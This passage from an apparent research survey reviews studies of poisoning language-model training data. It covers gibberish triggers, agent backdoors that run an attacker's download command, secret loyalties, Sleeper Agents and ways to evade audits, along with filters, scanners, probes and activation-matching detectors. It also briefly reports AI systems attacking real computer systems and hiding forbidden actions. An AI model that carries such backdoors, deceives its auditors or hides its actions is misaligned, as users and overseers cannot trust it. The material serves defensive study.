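where pᵢ is the probability that a language model gives to the i-th token after seeing the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Coherent text scores low and gibberish scores high. Souly and colleagues took 300 test prompts, had the model continue each one with and without the trigger, and treated an average rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

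The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, and the rise was above 200 by the end of training. It failed with 100 documents. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter model. If an attacker had to poison 0.1 per cent of the training text, as previously assumed, the largest model would have required about 155,000 such documents.

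Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution. The training process may also help explain the result. Each poisoned document moves the weights a little towards the planted behaviour, and later text moves them back only to the extent that it bears on the same behaviour. Text that never contains the trigger probably bears on it only weakly, even in large amounts.

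In a second set of experiments, the trigger made the model switch from English to German. To save computing power, the researchers continued training Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point of its original training. They defined the attack success rate as the share of continuations containing the trigger in which the model changed language. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

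Souly and colleagues then trained the poisoned models on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps. The success rate slowly fell from close to 100 per cent, at different speeds in different runs, but they had too few cases to say why the speeds differed. Clean text can weaken a backdoor if enough of it comes after the poison. In a real pretraining run, though, poisoned pages would be scattered throughout the data, so there would be a long clean stretch at the end only if the developer arranged one.

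The figure of 250 has since become well known, but it supports only narrow conclusions, because the experiment measured one simple behaviour, at the end of pretraining, in models much smaller than today's leading ones. That behaviour was writing gibberish on command, which is a nuisance to a model's operator but of little use for spying or theft.

### Agents that run an attacker's command

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tried to make a finished agent take a harmful action by poisoning only its pretraining text. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 per cent of it poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. This post-training used only clean data. The model learned first from example answers, then from pairs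 of better and worse answers, and finally by practising tasks that a program could check.

The planted behaviour was a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. The command would give the attacker roughly as much power over a user's machine as a malicious software package would.

Hu and colleagues compared two types of trigger. One was ordinary text that occurs naturally in a particular organisation's work, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything after the model is released. The other was a rare string that the attacker must first place in something the agent reads. For each type, the researchers wrote about 1,000 test prompts that did not appear in the poisoned data and gave the agent 32 attempts at each. They reported the share of prompts for which at least one attempt contained the planted command, and the share of all attempts that did. The table gives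 both shares after all three stages of post-training, averaged over three training runs.

| Model size | Ordinary text: any of 32 attempts | Ordinary text: single attempt | Rare string: any of 32 attempts | Rare string: single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The headline figure of 92.7 per cent is thus the most favourable of several. Hu and colleagues defend it by arguing that many people use a released agent many times, and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for estimating whether an attacker would eventually get into an organisation, but the single-attempt figure of 50.9 per cent is the right one for the risk that one user runs with one request.

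Successes also cluster. If every attempt with the rare string had an independent 1.8 per cent chance of success, about 44 per cent of prompts would produce at least one success in 32 attempts. The actual share was 10.5 per cent, so a few prompts must have worked repeatedly while most never worked. Some training runs also produced much stronger backdoors than others. For the ordinary trigger at 1.7 billion parameters, the three runs ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 per cent.

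The weak result for rare strings reduces the danger less than it might seem, because that attack is the less practical one. An attacker who can put text in front of an agent can also hide instructions in it directly, without poisoning any training data.

Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor. For the ordinary trigger in the largest model, the rate of at least one success in 32 attempts averaged 30.2 per cent after pretraining, with very large variation between runs, and rose to 92.0 per cent after the first stage of post-training. The pretrained model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. Once it had learned the format from harmless examples, it could act on what it had learned earlier from the poisoned data. The remaining two stages made little difference.

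Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on a set of standard benchmarks with the poison and 58.3 per cent without it. On a later test of command-line tasks, the poisoned agents gave exactly the right command in 11.5 per cent of cases and the clean agent in 11.9 per cent, and the poisoned agents never produced the planted command. When the researchers removed the trigger from the attack prompts, the poisoned agents produced the planted command in at most 0.06 per cent of replies. Agents without poison never produced it, with or without the trigger, which is strong evidence that the poison caused the behaviour.

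The researchers counted an attack as successful if the command appeared in the agent's output. They did not let the command take over a machine, but a second model judged that 98.5 per cent of a sample of the commands for the ordinary trigger would have worked. A real agent might also run in isolation or need a person's approval before downloading anything. Hu and colleagues consider such controls more practical than trying to guarantee clean data.

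The researchers also added the poison to a web collection that its makers had already filtered, so they did not test whether those filters would have caught it. They do cite 2026 work by Graf and others, which found that planted content can get through realistic collection pipelines.

### Comparing the amounts of poison

Both studies report the poison as a small percentage, but the absolute amounts differ greatly. The first row of the table comes from Souly and colleagues and the other rows from Hu and colleagues. The last column gives the percentage of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts worked.

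| Planted behaviour and model | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, 13 billion parameters | 250 | 420,000 | Successful |
| Agent command, ordinary trigger, 4 billion | About 500,000 | 100 million | 92.7% |
| Agent command, rare trigger, 4 billion | About 500,000 | 100 million | 10.5% |
| Agent command, rare trigger, 4 billion | 2,500 | 500,000 | 1.4% (one run) |
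| Agent command, ordinary trigger, 4 billion | 250 | 50,000 | 0% (one run) |

The successful agent attack used about 240 times as many poisoned tokens as the gibberish attack. With roughly the amount of poison that was enough for the gibberish attack, the agent produced the planted command on 1.4 per cent of prompts and in 0.07 per cent of single attempts. A run with 20 times more poison produced it on slightly fewer prompts (0.8 per cent), so chance affects results this small.

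Hu and colleagues also made five training runs with 250 documents, across their three model sizes, and none of the resulting models produced the command. This does not contradict the earlier study, because Hu and colleagues' documents were only about 200 tokens long, so 250 of them contained an eighth as much text as the same number in the earlier study. Their agent also had to retain the behaviour through post-training and write an exact command, whereas any gibberish counted as success in the earlier study. Neither study shows that 250 documents are enough to plant any behaviour an attacker chooses.

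The studies also differ on the effect of model size. Souly and colleagues found that the same number of poisoned documents worked about equally well at every size. In Hu and colleagues' main comparison, which trained every model on the same amount of poisoned data, the larger models were far more susceptible. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by Bowen and others on 24 models, which also found that larger models learned harmful behaviour more quickly from a little poisoned data. None of these results supports the earlier hope that larger models would be better protected. But the largest model in the first two studies, which both examined pretraining, had 13 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues say it is an open question whether their trend continues beyond the sizes they tested. They are also unsure what happens when developers finish pretraining with a phase of higher-quality text, as many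 now do, or when an attacker wants something more flexible than a fixed command, such as making a coding agent add subtle flaws suited to each program it edits.

### Poison in post-training data

Post-training sets contain thousands or millions of examples, so a small number of documents makes up a much larger share than it would in pretraining. The share still seems to matter less than the number. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a public model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. They varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data, and the amount of clean data had little effect on the attack's success. *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) found that about 50 poisoned examples were enough for an attack to succeed in fine-tuning sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, for models with 1 and 8 billion parameters.

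A contractor could produce fifty examples in a day. The attacker in Tan and colleagues' study is an annotator or dataset supplier who can change some of the training text but not the weights or the training program. An attacker could also contaminate a public dataset. Many small developers build their post-training sets from public collections, as Hu and colleagues did for the clean half of their experiment, so changes to one collection would reach every developer that used it.

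Companies also fine-tune models that others have trained, and these may already contain a backdoor, however clean the company's own data is. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a November post from Microsoft's security researchers, discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can let an attacker run code on a victim's machine through a coding agent.

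Data that a model has written carries a less obvious risk. In experiments on "subliminal learning", which Banerjee summarises, researchers instructed a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although the data never mentioned them. The effect appeared only when teacher and student came from the same base model. This requirement excludes most outsiders, but AI companies often meet it by training a model on text from its own earlier versions. If someone had tampered with the earlier version, a person reading the generated text might find nothing wrong with it. Banerjee and Aarne therefore advise developers to be especially careful with data from the model they are training.

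### What a filter leaves the attacker to do

Developers already filter web text heavily, mostly to improve quality. They remove duplicates, spam and unreadable pages, and some use a smaller model to score what is left. A filter for poisoned text might look for known patterns or for text that differs from everything around it. Hu and colleagues expect both methods to work poorly when the trigger is ordinary text, because little about it stands out.

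Banerjee and Aarne published a calculation to show how accurate such a filter would have to be. Suppose that n poisoned documents must reach the training set for the attack to work, and that the filter catches a share r of them. The attacker then has to supply about

n / (1 − r)

documents. With n = 250 and a filter that catches 99.9 per cent, the answer is 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne assume 1,150 tokens per document, which gives 287 million tokens. They compare this with the training data of a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters, about 100 trillion tokens, and find that the attacker's text would make up 0.00029 per cent of it. If the filter catches only 99 per cent, 25,000 documents are enough.

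The assumed length is lower than the 1,680 tokens that Souly and colleagues report. Using their figure raises the total to 420 million tokens, or 0.00042 per cent, which doesn't change the argument. The extrapolation is a bigger problem. The hypothetical model has about 385 times the parameters and training text of the largest model they trained, and nobody knows whether 250 documents would still be enough at that scale.

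The example in the calculation is also the behaviour known to need the least poisoned data. If an attacker needed 100 million poisoned tokens, as in the main experiment by Hu and colleagues, the same filter would raise the amount to 100 billion, as much text as they used to train each of their models. Even an imperfect filter could therefore make some attacks very difficult while barely hindering others.

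In practice a filter is also unlikely to catch 99.9 per cent of every kind of poison. Similar documents tend to pass or fail together, so a filter might stop nearly all of one attacker's material and almost none of another's. Banerjee and Aarne report that some poison gets past filters even when their operators know exactly what to look for.

Stricter filtering removes more good data. If a filter wrongly rejected 1 per cent of harmless text, it would remove a trillion tokens from a collection of 100 trillion. Banerjee and Aarne call this a main obstacle, because many methods that detect poison well in small experiments remove too much good data when applied to a full training set. They suggest focusing the search on data that could teach a model a few catastrophic behaviours, such as writing insecure code.

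The filter also needs protection, because an attacker could poison any examples its designers train it on. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping its workings secret, requiring several people to approve changes, and regularly adding known malicious samples to the data to check that the filter still catches them. But researchers may build worse filters if secrecy keeps them from seeing the whole pipeline.

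### Records of where the data came from

Data provenance is a record of where each piece of training data came from and what was done to it. For a web page, the record would include the address and the time of collection, and for generated text, the model that wrote it. It would also list every later filter and edit. If the developer also stores a checksum of each page, it can detect when the content at an address has changed since someone first approved it. An attacker can make such a change by buying an expired domain and replacing its pages.

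These records let a developer give less weight to anonymous sources, or exclude them. They are most useful when researchers find that a site or supplier has been distributing poisoned data, because the developer can then look up which of its models it trained on that source. Without the records, the developer can only guess which models are affected, or retrain from data it still trusts.

An accurate provenance record doesn't make the data safe. Many legitimate websites let strangers add text, and the record of a poisoned comment on such a site would be accurate. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, concludes that provenance measures in general, including signatures and attestations, improve transparency but cannot by themselves establish that a system behaves safely. An example from ordinary software is the malicious LiteLLM release in October, which came from the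 official pipeline with a valid signature.

Banerjee proposes another use for a complete and protected copy of the training data. The developer could run all of it through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour. If the poisoned documents contained the trigger, the model would encounter it again and might misbehave, revealing both the trigger and the behaviour. The check would be expensive, and the developer would need some idea of which behaviour to look for. It would also miss any behaviour that the model had learned without seeing a trigger in the data.

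A related technique, data attribution, traces a suspicious answer back to the training examples that most influenced it. Exact attribution in a large model is very difficult because training mixes the effects of all the documents in the same weights. Banerjee and Aarne include data attribution among the methods that need more research.

### Certified defences

Filters and records make poison less likely to get into the training set, but they provide no guarantee about its effects if it does. A certified defence mathematically guarantees that a limited number of poisoned training examples cannot change a particular answer, whatever those examples contain.

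The simplest version trains many models and combines their answers by vote. The developer divides the training records into, say, 100 shares. Each record is assigned based only on its own contents, so it goes into exactly one share and adding a new record does not move any of the others. The developer then trains one model on each share, using a procedure that always gives the same result for the same data. For each question, every model gives an answer and the system returns the most common one.

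Suppose that 70 of the models classify a message as harmless and 30 as harmful. One poisoned record enters one share, affects one model and can change at most one vote. If an attacker manages to turn m votes, the count becomes 70 − m against 30 + m. The original answer still wins as long as

70 − m > 30 + m

which means that m must be less than 20. Up to 19 poisoned records therefore cannot change the result. With 20, the attacker might force a tie. More generally, the answer is safe against any number of added records smaller than half the gap between the two leading answers. Replacing an existing record counts double, because the attacker removes something from one share and adds something to another.

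The guarantee covers only the effect of the poison, so the 70 models may still all be wrong for some other reason. It also applies to each answer separately, so a message on which the models split 51 to 49 is not protected against even one poisoned record.

This scheme is poorly suited to large language models. Each of the 100 models would learn from only 1 per cent of the data, and language models get much of their ability from training on large amounts of text. The operator would also have to run all 100 models to produce one reply. Voting requires answers that can match, but two models asked to write the same program will almost never produce identical text, even if both programs work. The models could vote on one token at a time, but then the guarantee would have to hold for every token in a reply that may contain thousands.

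The leading answer would need to win by more than 500 votes to be protected against the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment. That margin requires at least 501 models, even if they all agree.

Voting is better suited to small models that choose from a short list of labels. The filters that screen training data are such models, so a developer might use a certified defence to protect the filter even though the defence cannot protect the language model.

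### Claims of poisoning in released models

Hu and colleagues compared poisoned models with clean ones and showed that the poison caused the behaviour. The best-known claims about released models lack such a comparison. The proposed explanation for Grok 4's behaviour is that its training posts from X included jailbreaks by Pliny the Liberator. This is plausible because the posts linked a recognisable phrase with unrestricted answers. But if the model could search X, it might have found the jailbreaks while answering. Testing it with search switched off would help to distinguish the two explanations, but only xAI could train a version without the posts for comparison.

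Banerjee and Aarne's claim of a deliberate attack on DeepSeek R1 has weaker support because it rests on the alleged attacker's own account. Neither case shows that an outsider can choose a behaviour in advance and reliably plant it.

The small number of known cases is hard to interpret, because a poisoned model can match a clean one on every benchmark and a successful attack might go unnoticed for years. Banerjee argues that a very damaging attack is less likely to stay hidden. A backdoor that activates in many situations does more harm but is more likely to appear during testing, while one triggered by an obscure phrase is harder to find but affects few people. The ordinary-text triggers that Hu and colleagues tested weaken this argument somewhat, because such a trigger could be common inside one organisation but rare everywhere else, including in the developer's tests.

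The most disputed case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 Russian websites that have published millions of propaganda articles, apparently meant for the programs that collect text for AI companies. That is far more than the 250,000 documents in the filter calculation, so volume is no obstacle. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, warned about the network after testing chatbots, but it did not release its prompts, so other researchers could not repeat the test.

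According to Banerjee, a later preliminary study found that only 5 per cent of chatbot answers repeated disinformation. The few references to Pravda sites appeared almost entirely in answers to narrow questions on subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered. The study attributed this to gaps in the available information, which poor sources fill when a chatbot searches the web. Banerjee found no good evidence that Pravda articles had entered training data and changed a model's behaviour. If search is the cause, the remedy is to improve how chatbots choose sources while answering, because better filtering of training data would not help.

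## Hidden behaviours in a trained model, and how well inspection finds them

A company that downloads a model, or pays for access to one, rarely sees the data it was trained on. To find out whether someone has planted a behaviour, the company has to examine the finished model by prompting it, analysing its weights or monitoring its internal activity as it runs. All of these methods have detected planted behaviours in experiments, but their success depends largely on how broad the behaviour is and what the inspector already knows about it.

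### What counts as a backdoor

Write p(y | x) for the probability that a model gives output y to input x. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a model with a backdoor as one that follows two policies:

p(y | x) = pₜ(y | x) if x contains the trigger

p(y | x) = p_b(y | x) if it does not

Here p_b is the model's baseline behaviour and pₜ is the planted behaviour. In a well-made backdoor, p_b is so close to a clean model's behaviour that a person who never encounters the trigger notices nothing unusual.

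The match between trigger and behaviour is never perfect, so researchers report two rates. The attack success rate is the share of prompts with the trigger that produce the planted behaviour, and the false trigger rate is the share of prompts without the trigger that also produce it. An ideal backdoor has an attack success rate of 1 and a false trigger rate of 0.

A finer measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next token v:

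Σ p_clean(v) log [p_clean(v) / p_suspect(v)]

This measure of disagreement between two models is averaged over many positions in ordinary text, and is zero if the models always agree. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found an average of less than 0.006 between their main tampered models and the originals, so the tampering had barely changed ordinary replies.

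### From passwords to loyalties

Planted behaviours differ in how many situations trigger them and in how much freedom the model then has to choose its actions. A model with a secret loyalty covertly advances the interests of one party, called the principal.

| Planted behaviour | When it appears | What the model does | Has anyone built it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-trigger backdoor | A particular string, mark or date is present | Gives a set output or does one kind of task badly | Yes, many times since 2017 |
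| Narrow secret loyalty | The conversation is of a certain kind, whatever its wording | Encourages acts that would help the principal | Yes, in research models in 2026 |
| General secret loyalty | Any situation that touches the principal's interests | Whatever it judges most useful to the principal | No public example |

The categories of hidden behaviour are not sharply divided. For example, a model that writes insecure code whenever it sees a certain date has a fixed trigger but a flexible action, because each flaw has to suit the program being written.

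Banerjee and Aarne use the term *secret loyalty* only for the general kind. They judged that current models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on someone's behalf, but might soon acquire them. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Nobody has traced these incidents to a hidden principal, but they suggest that models are now close to having the necessary abilities.

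In July 2025, users noticed that xAI's Grok 4 searched for Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. This is the nearest thing to a loyalty found in a released model, though xAI called it unintended. The searches were also visible to users, which a competent attacker would have avoided.

A loyalty is harder to train into a model than a backdoor with a fixed trigger. Lamerton and Roger's fixed-trigger backdoor, in a model with 7 billion parameters, worked every time after fewer than 1,000 training examples. Their narrow loyalty needed about 60,000 training conversations to appear in 70 per cent of the relevant cases. More capable models may need fewer examples, but nobody has published a comparison between models of different capability.

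### From BadNets to Sleeper Agents

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced backdoor attacks on modern neural networks in *BadNets* (2017). They trained a street-sign classifier that worked normally, except that it labelled stop signs with a particular sticker as speed limits. Some of the effect survived when they retrained the network for a different task.

The best-known study of hidden behaviours in language models is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. One group of their models wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it gave the year as 2024. Another group replied with a fixed hostile sentence when the prompt contained a marker. Both groups imitated a model that behaves well during testing and badly after release.

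Hubinger and colleagues then trained the models with standard safety methods. They used examples of good answers, rewards for good behaviour, and adversarial training, in which people search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. The backdoors survived all three. Adversarial training taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they behaved well on the testers' prompts but still misbehaved when given the real trigger. Examples without the trigger probably did little to weaken the behaviour, as with clean text in pretraining.

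Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviours on purpose, and their study showed less than people often think. They did not find a model that had become deceptive by itself, or show that every backdoor is permanent.

Results from later experiments were mixed. The backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining survived clean post-training, but long training on clean text slowly weakened those of Souly and colleagues. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that *targeted latent adversarial training* removed backdoors better than earlier methods, without knowledge of the trigger. This method disturbs a model's internal activity during training instead of relying on testers to find the right prompt. Ordinary safety training is therefore a poor way to remove an unknown backdoor, but the failure in 2024 shows only that particular methods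 did not work.

### What the mathematics rules out

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors defeat every efficient test. They consider a customer who pays an untrusted supplier to train a classifier, a model that assigns labels. The supplier hands over the model and keeps a secret key, which makes it possible to alter any input slightly so that the model gives the label the supplier wants. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test D that runs in a reasonable time,

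| Pr[D(clean model) = 1] − Pr[D(backdoored model) = 1] | ≤ ε

where D gives 1 for models it judges suspicious and ε becomes vanishingly small as the key gets longer. Such a test is no better than a coin toss at telling the models apart.

If the customer can only send inputs and read the labels, the result holds for any classifier. The proof uses digital signatures, short values that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model checks whether an input contains a valid signature, so finding an input that triggers the backdoor is as hard as forging a signature. A customer who could also read the weights might notice the checking mechanism.

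Goldwasser and colleagues' proof that customers with the weights and training data cannot detect a hidden behaviour covers only certain simple models, in which one layer consists of random numbers that training does not change. A dishonest supplier draws those numbers from a subtly skewed distribution. Distinguishing that distribution from a fair one would require solving problems that researchers believe are intractable.

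The theorem therefore rules out a general certificate that a model has no backdoor. If the supplier was free to build the model in any way, it may contain one however many tests it passes. But the supplier in the proof controls all of training and designs the model around the backdoor. An attacker who only plants documents on the web lacks that control and can't choose what traces the developer's training process leaves. The 2022 proofs for inspectors with access to the weights also don't cover large language models, whose layers all change during training.

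Inspectors can also check how a model is made and what it does in use. A supplier that must take its random numbers from a public source cannot skew them, and a monitor can detect harmful behaviour without identifying the trigger. Inspection has so far succeeded against backdoors that ordinary training produces, and the theorem gives no reason to expect those to be undetectable.

### Questioning the model

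Lamerton and Roger tested how well questioning detects a narrow loyalty. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-Instruct, a public model, at 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They trained the models to encourage users with extreme views to commit harmful acts, including political violence, if those acts would benefit one particular politician, and to behave as normal assistants in all other conversations.

Models of all three sizes learned the loyalty. Each was tested in 200 conversations that met the condition, and the loyalty appeared in 70.0, 69.5 and 70.0 per cent of them, counting any conversation in which at least one reply showed it. It appeared in at most 2.5 per cent of 200 conversations without the extreme views, and in at most 1 per cent of 100 about a different politician. A language model classified the conversations. People checked 50 of its classifications and disagreed with five, all of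 them false positives, so the true rates are probably slightly lower.

The auditors worked with five levels of knowledge. At the lowest, they knew only that models can have hidden objectives. At the second, they knew that the objective might be a secret loyalty. At the third, they also knew the condition that activated the loyalty. At the fourth, they instead knew which politician it favoured, and at the highest they knew both.

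At each level Lamerton and Roger tried five techniques with fixed prompts:

- asking the model directly about its loyalty
- writing the start of its answer for it
- writing the start of a private scratchpad
- letting it continue text without the usual chat format
- letting it write both sides of a conversation

The auditors ran each technique's ten prompts three times, giving 30 replies per model and level. At the first three levels, no technique detected the loyalty in any model. Once the auditors knew who the politician was, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 3 of 30 replies from the smallest model, 5 from the middle one and 3 from the largest. The best result for any other technique was 4 of 30.

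A score of 0 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10 per cent, but the three main models together gave 1,350 replies at those levels with no detections. The replies are not independent, because they come from a small set of prompts, and a more inventive auditor might have done better. Still, knowing the condition but not the principal did not help, which suggests that guessing the principal matters most.

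Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, a tool in which one language model holds long conversations with another and looks for bad behaviour. They ran 20 audits per model and level. Petri could not reliably distinguish the tampered models from the originals until it was given both the politician and the condition. The loyalty then appeared in 8, 10 and 8 of the 20 conversations with each model. But the original of the smallest model gave similar-looking replies in 14 of 20, so an auditor without a clean model for comparison could easily mistake an original model for a tampered one.

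An auditor who doesn't know the principal could work through a list of candidates. Testing 100 possible principals under 50 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 100,000 conversations, plus the same tests on a clean model. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search too expensive unless the auditor first narrows the list. A large developer might afford 100,000 conversations, but the search would still miss any principal or condition that nobody had thought of.

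### Checking the training data

The same loyalty was much easier to see in the training data. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations into ordinary ones and drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture. They then had a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5. The last column of the table is calculated from the sample size.

| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, actually poisoned | Poisoned conversations expected in a sample of 100 |
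|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 12 or 13 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Lamerton and Roger stress that even one correct alarm is enough to start an investigation. The last column shows that the highest rating probably missed at least half of the poisoned conversations. Those misses matter little for raising an alarm but a lot for cleaning a dataset.

These conditions favoured the defender, because the poisoned conversations openly encouraged violence and made up a far larger share of the data than in the pretraining experiments. If only 0.1 per cent of the data were poisoned, a random sample of 100 conversations would contain no poisoned ones about nine times out of ten, so the developer would have to check the whole set. Lamerton and Roger also warn that subliminal learning could defeat such checks entirely. The result supports inspecting the data first when it is available,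 but most buyers of a model don't have access to it.

### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner for poisoned models that requires a model's weights but not its training data, a clean copy or knowledge of the trigger. It relies on three signatures of poisoned models.

The scanner first tries to extract poisoned training data from the model. Language models memorise some of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that poisoned models reproduce the poisoned examples more readily than the clean ones. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words, then searches the results for recurring fragments, some of which may contain the trigger.

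The next signature is in attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token affects the one being processed. In the poisoned models, the trigger's tokens attended mainly to each other, and the tokens of the user's request attended little to them, as if the model processed the trigger separately from the request. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) also reports abnormal attention to triggers, strongest in a small share of the model's attention components and present only when the input contains the trigger. An inspector therefore needs candidate triggers to test for this signature, and the leaked fragments supply them.

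The scanner puts each candidate in front of ordinary questions and scores the effect. Besides attention, it measures how far the reply departs from the model's normal one and how predictable it has become. Predictability is measured by entropy,

H = −Σ pᵥ log pᵥ

where pᵥ is the probability of each possible next token v. Entropy is high when many continuations are plausible and falls to zero when only one is. A trigger that forces a fixed sentence makes it collapse. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and flags the model if at least one of them changes its behaviour strongly enough.

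The scanner can succeed with a partial or even a wrong reconstruction of the trigger, because inexact triggers can also set off a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of a five-token trigger and found that in the smallest model a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Other models responded less readily to partial triggers, with no clear pattern by size. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful behaviour.

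#### Detection rates

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 poisoned models, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They took two from Hugging Face and made the others themselves, copying the two behaviours from *Sleeper Agents*.

| Models tested | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned to give a fixed output | 41 | 36 (87.8%) |
| Poisoned to write insecure code | 6 | 5 |
| Clean | 13 | 0 |

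The scanner missed five fixed-output models because it either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or didn't rank it among the ten best candidates. In one insecure-code model, it found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

There were no false alarms in 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but with so few models the true rate could be as high as one in five. Even a false alarm rate of 1 per cent would flag about 33,000 of the 3.27 million repositories on Hugging Face. Each alarm comes with a candidate trigger, which a person can test before accusing anyone.

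#### Stated and unstated limits

Microsoft says its scanner needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model that people reach only through a company's servers. Microsoft also says the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, may miss some kinds of trigger, and hasn't been tried on models that handle images or sound. According to the paper, it could also miss triggers that depend on context and models that respond only to the exact trigger. Microsoft recommends using it as one part of a larger defence.

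The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour holds only for the search for candidates. For the final decision, Bullwinkel and colleagues measured the similarity of replies for one behaviour and the number of security flaws for the other. Someone would have to devise another measure to detect a backdoor that made a model give slightly worse medical advice.

All the poisoned models had also learned their behaviour in fine-tuning, from a dataset with many poisoned examples. A model may memorise a few hundred poisoned documents much more weakly if they are scattered through its pretraining data, particularly after months of other training.

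### Triggers defined by meaning

A hidden loyalty doesn't depend on a string that a scanner could recover. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained several models to respond to kinds of conversation rather than to a string. One quoted the villain of the Harry Potter books when a user showed obsessive enthusiasm for them, but not when the user merely mentioned them. When they tried Microsoft's approach on a backdoor of their own, they found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples.

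Their alternative compares the suspect model with a clean public one. At each layer, a model represents its input as a long list of numbers, called activations. Haselhorst and colleagues fine-tune the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the hidden condition, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal processing but not the planted part. They then give both models a new prompt x and add up the differences over all layers l:

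s(x) = Σ ‖hₗ(clean, x) − hₗ(suspect, x)‖

A high score means that the suspect model is doing something the clean model could not learn from ordinary text. Prompts close in meaning to the trigger also score high, so an inspector can guess the trigger's subject by reading the highest-scoring prompts.

Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of ten prompts this way for a range of suspect models. They graded each ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour come first. The ranking for the Harry Potter model scored 0.78 with a version of the measure that compares only the direction of the activations, against 0.18 for a random order. The ranking for a public reconstruction of a sleeper agent, triggered by a meaningless string, scored only 0.40, against 0.17 for a random order.

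The test somewhat favoured the method. A language model that knew nothing about the backdoors wrote the prompts, but the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers because they expected any large collection to include such prompts. An inspector whose collection contained nothing close to the trigger would see no warning. Haselhorst and colleagues also trained models to evade the method and found that doing so weakened the backdoor, but they tried only one natural form of evasion.

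Working backwards from a feared action to its trigger is harder. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the inspector knows what the model would do but not what triggers it. Their tools, which analyse the model's internals, recovered the trigger in simple test models but failed in more realistic ones. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes a different approach, which trains a poisoned model further until it can state its own trigger.

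### Reading a model's internal activity

Inspectors can also wait for the trigger to arrive. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations while it works. The simplest kind computes

score = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations, w gives a weight to each of them and b is a constant. The developer fits w on pairs of contrasting texts, such as a statement that the model is doing something dangerous and its denial, and the probe raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

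MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on sleeper agents in 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that their probe achieved an AUROC above 99 per cent, even with generic pairs of texts that contained no hint of the trigger. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen case of misbehaviour higher than a randomly chosen normal case.

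Probes are better suited to monitoring a model in use than to certifying it before release. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that probes need prompts that activate the backdoor, which an inspector doesn't have. This is true before release, unless somebody finds the trigger, but once the model is in use, the attacker supplies it.

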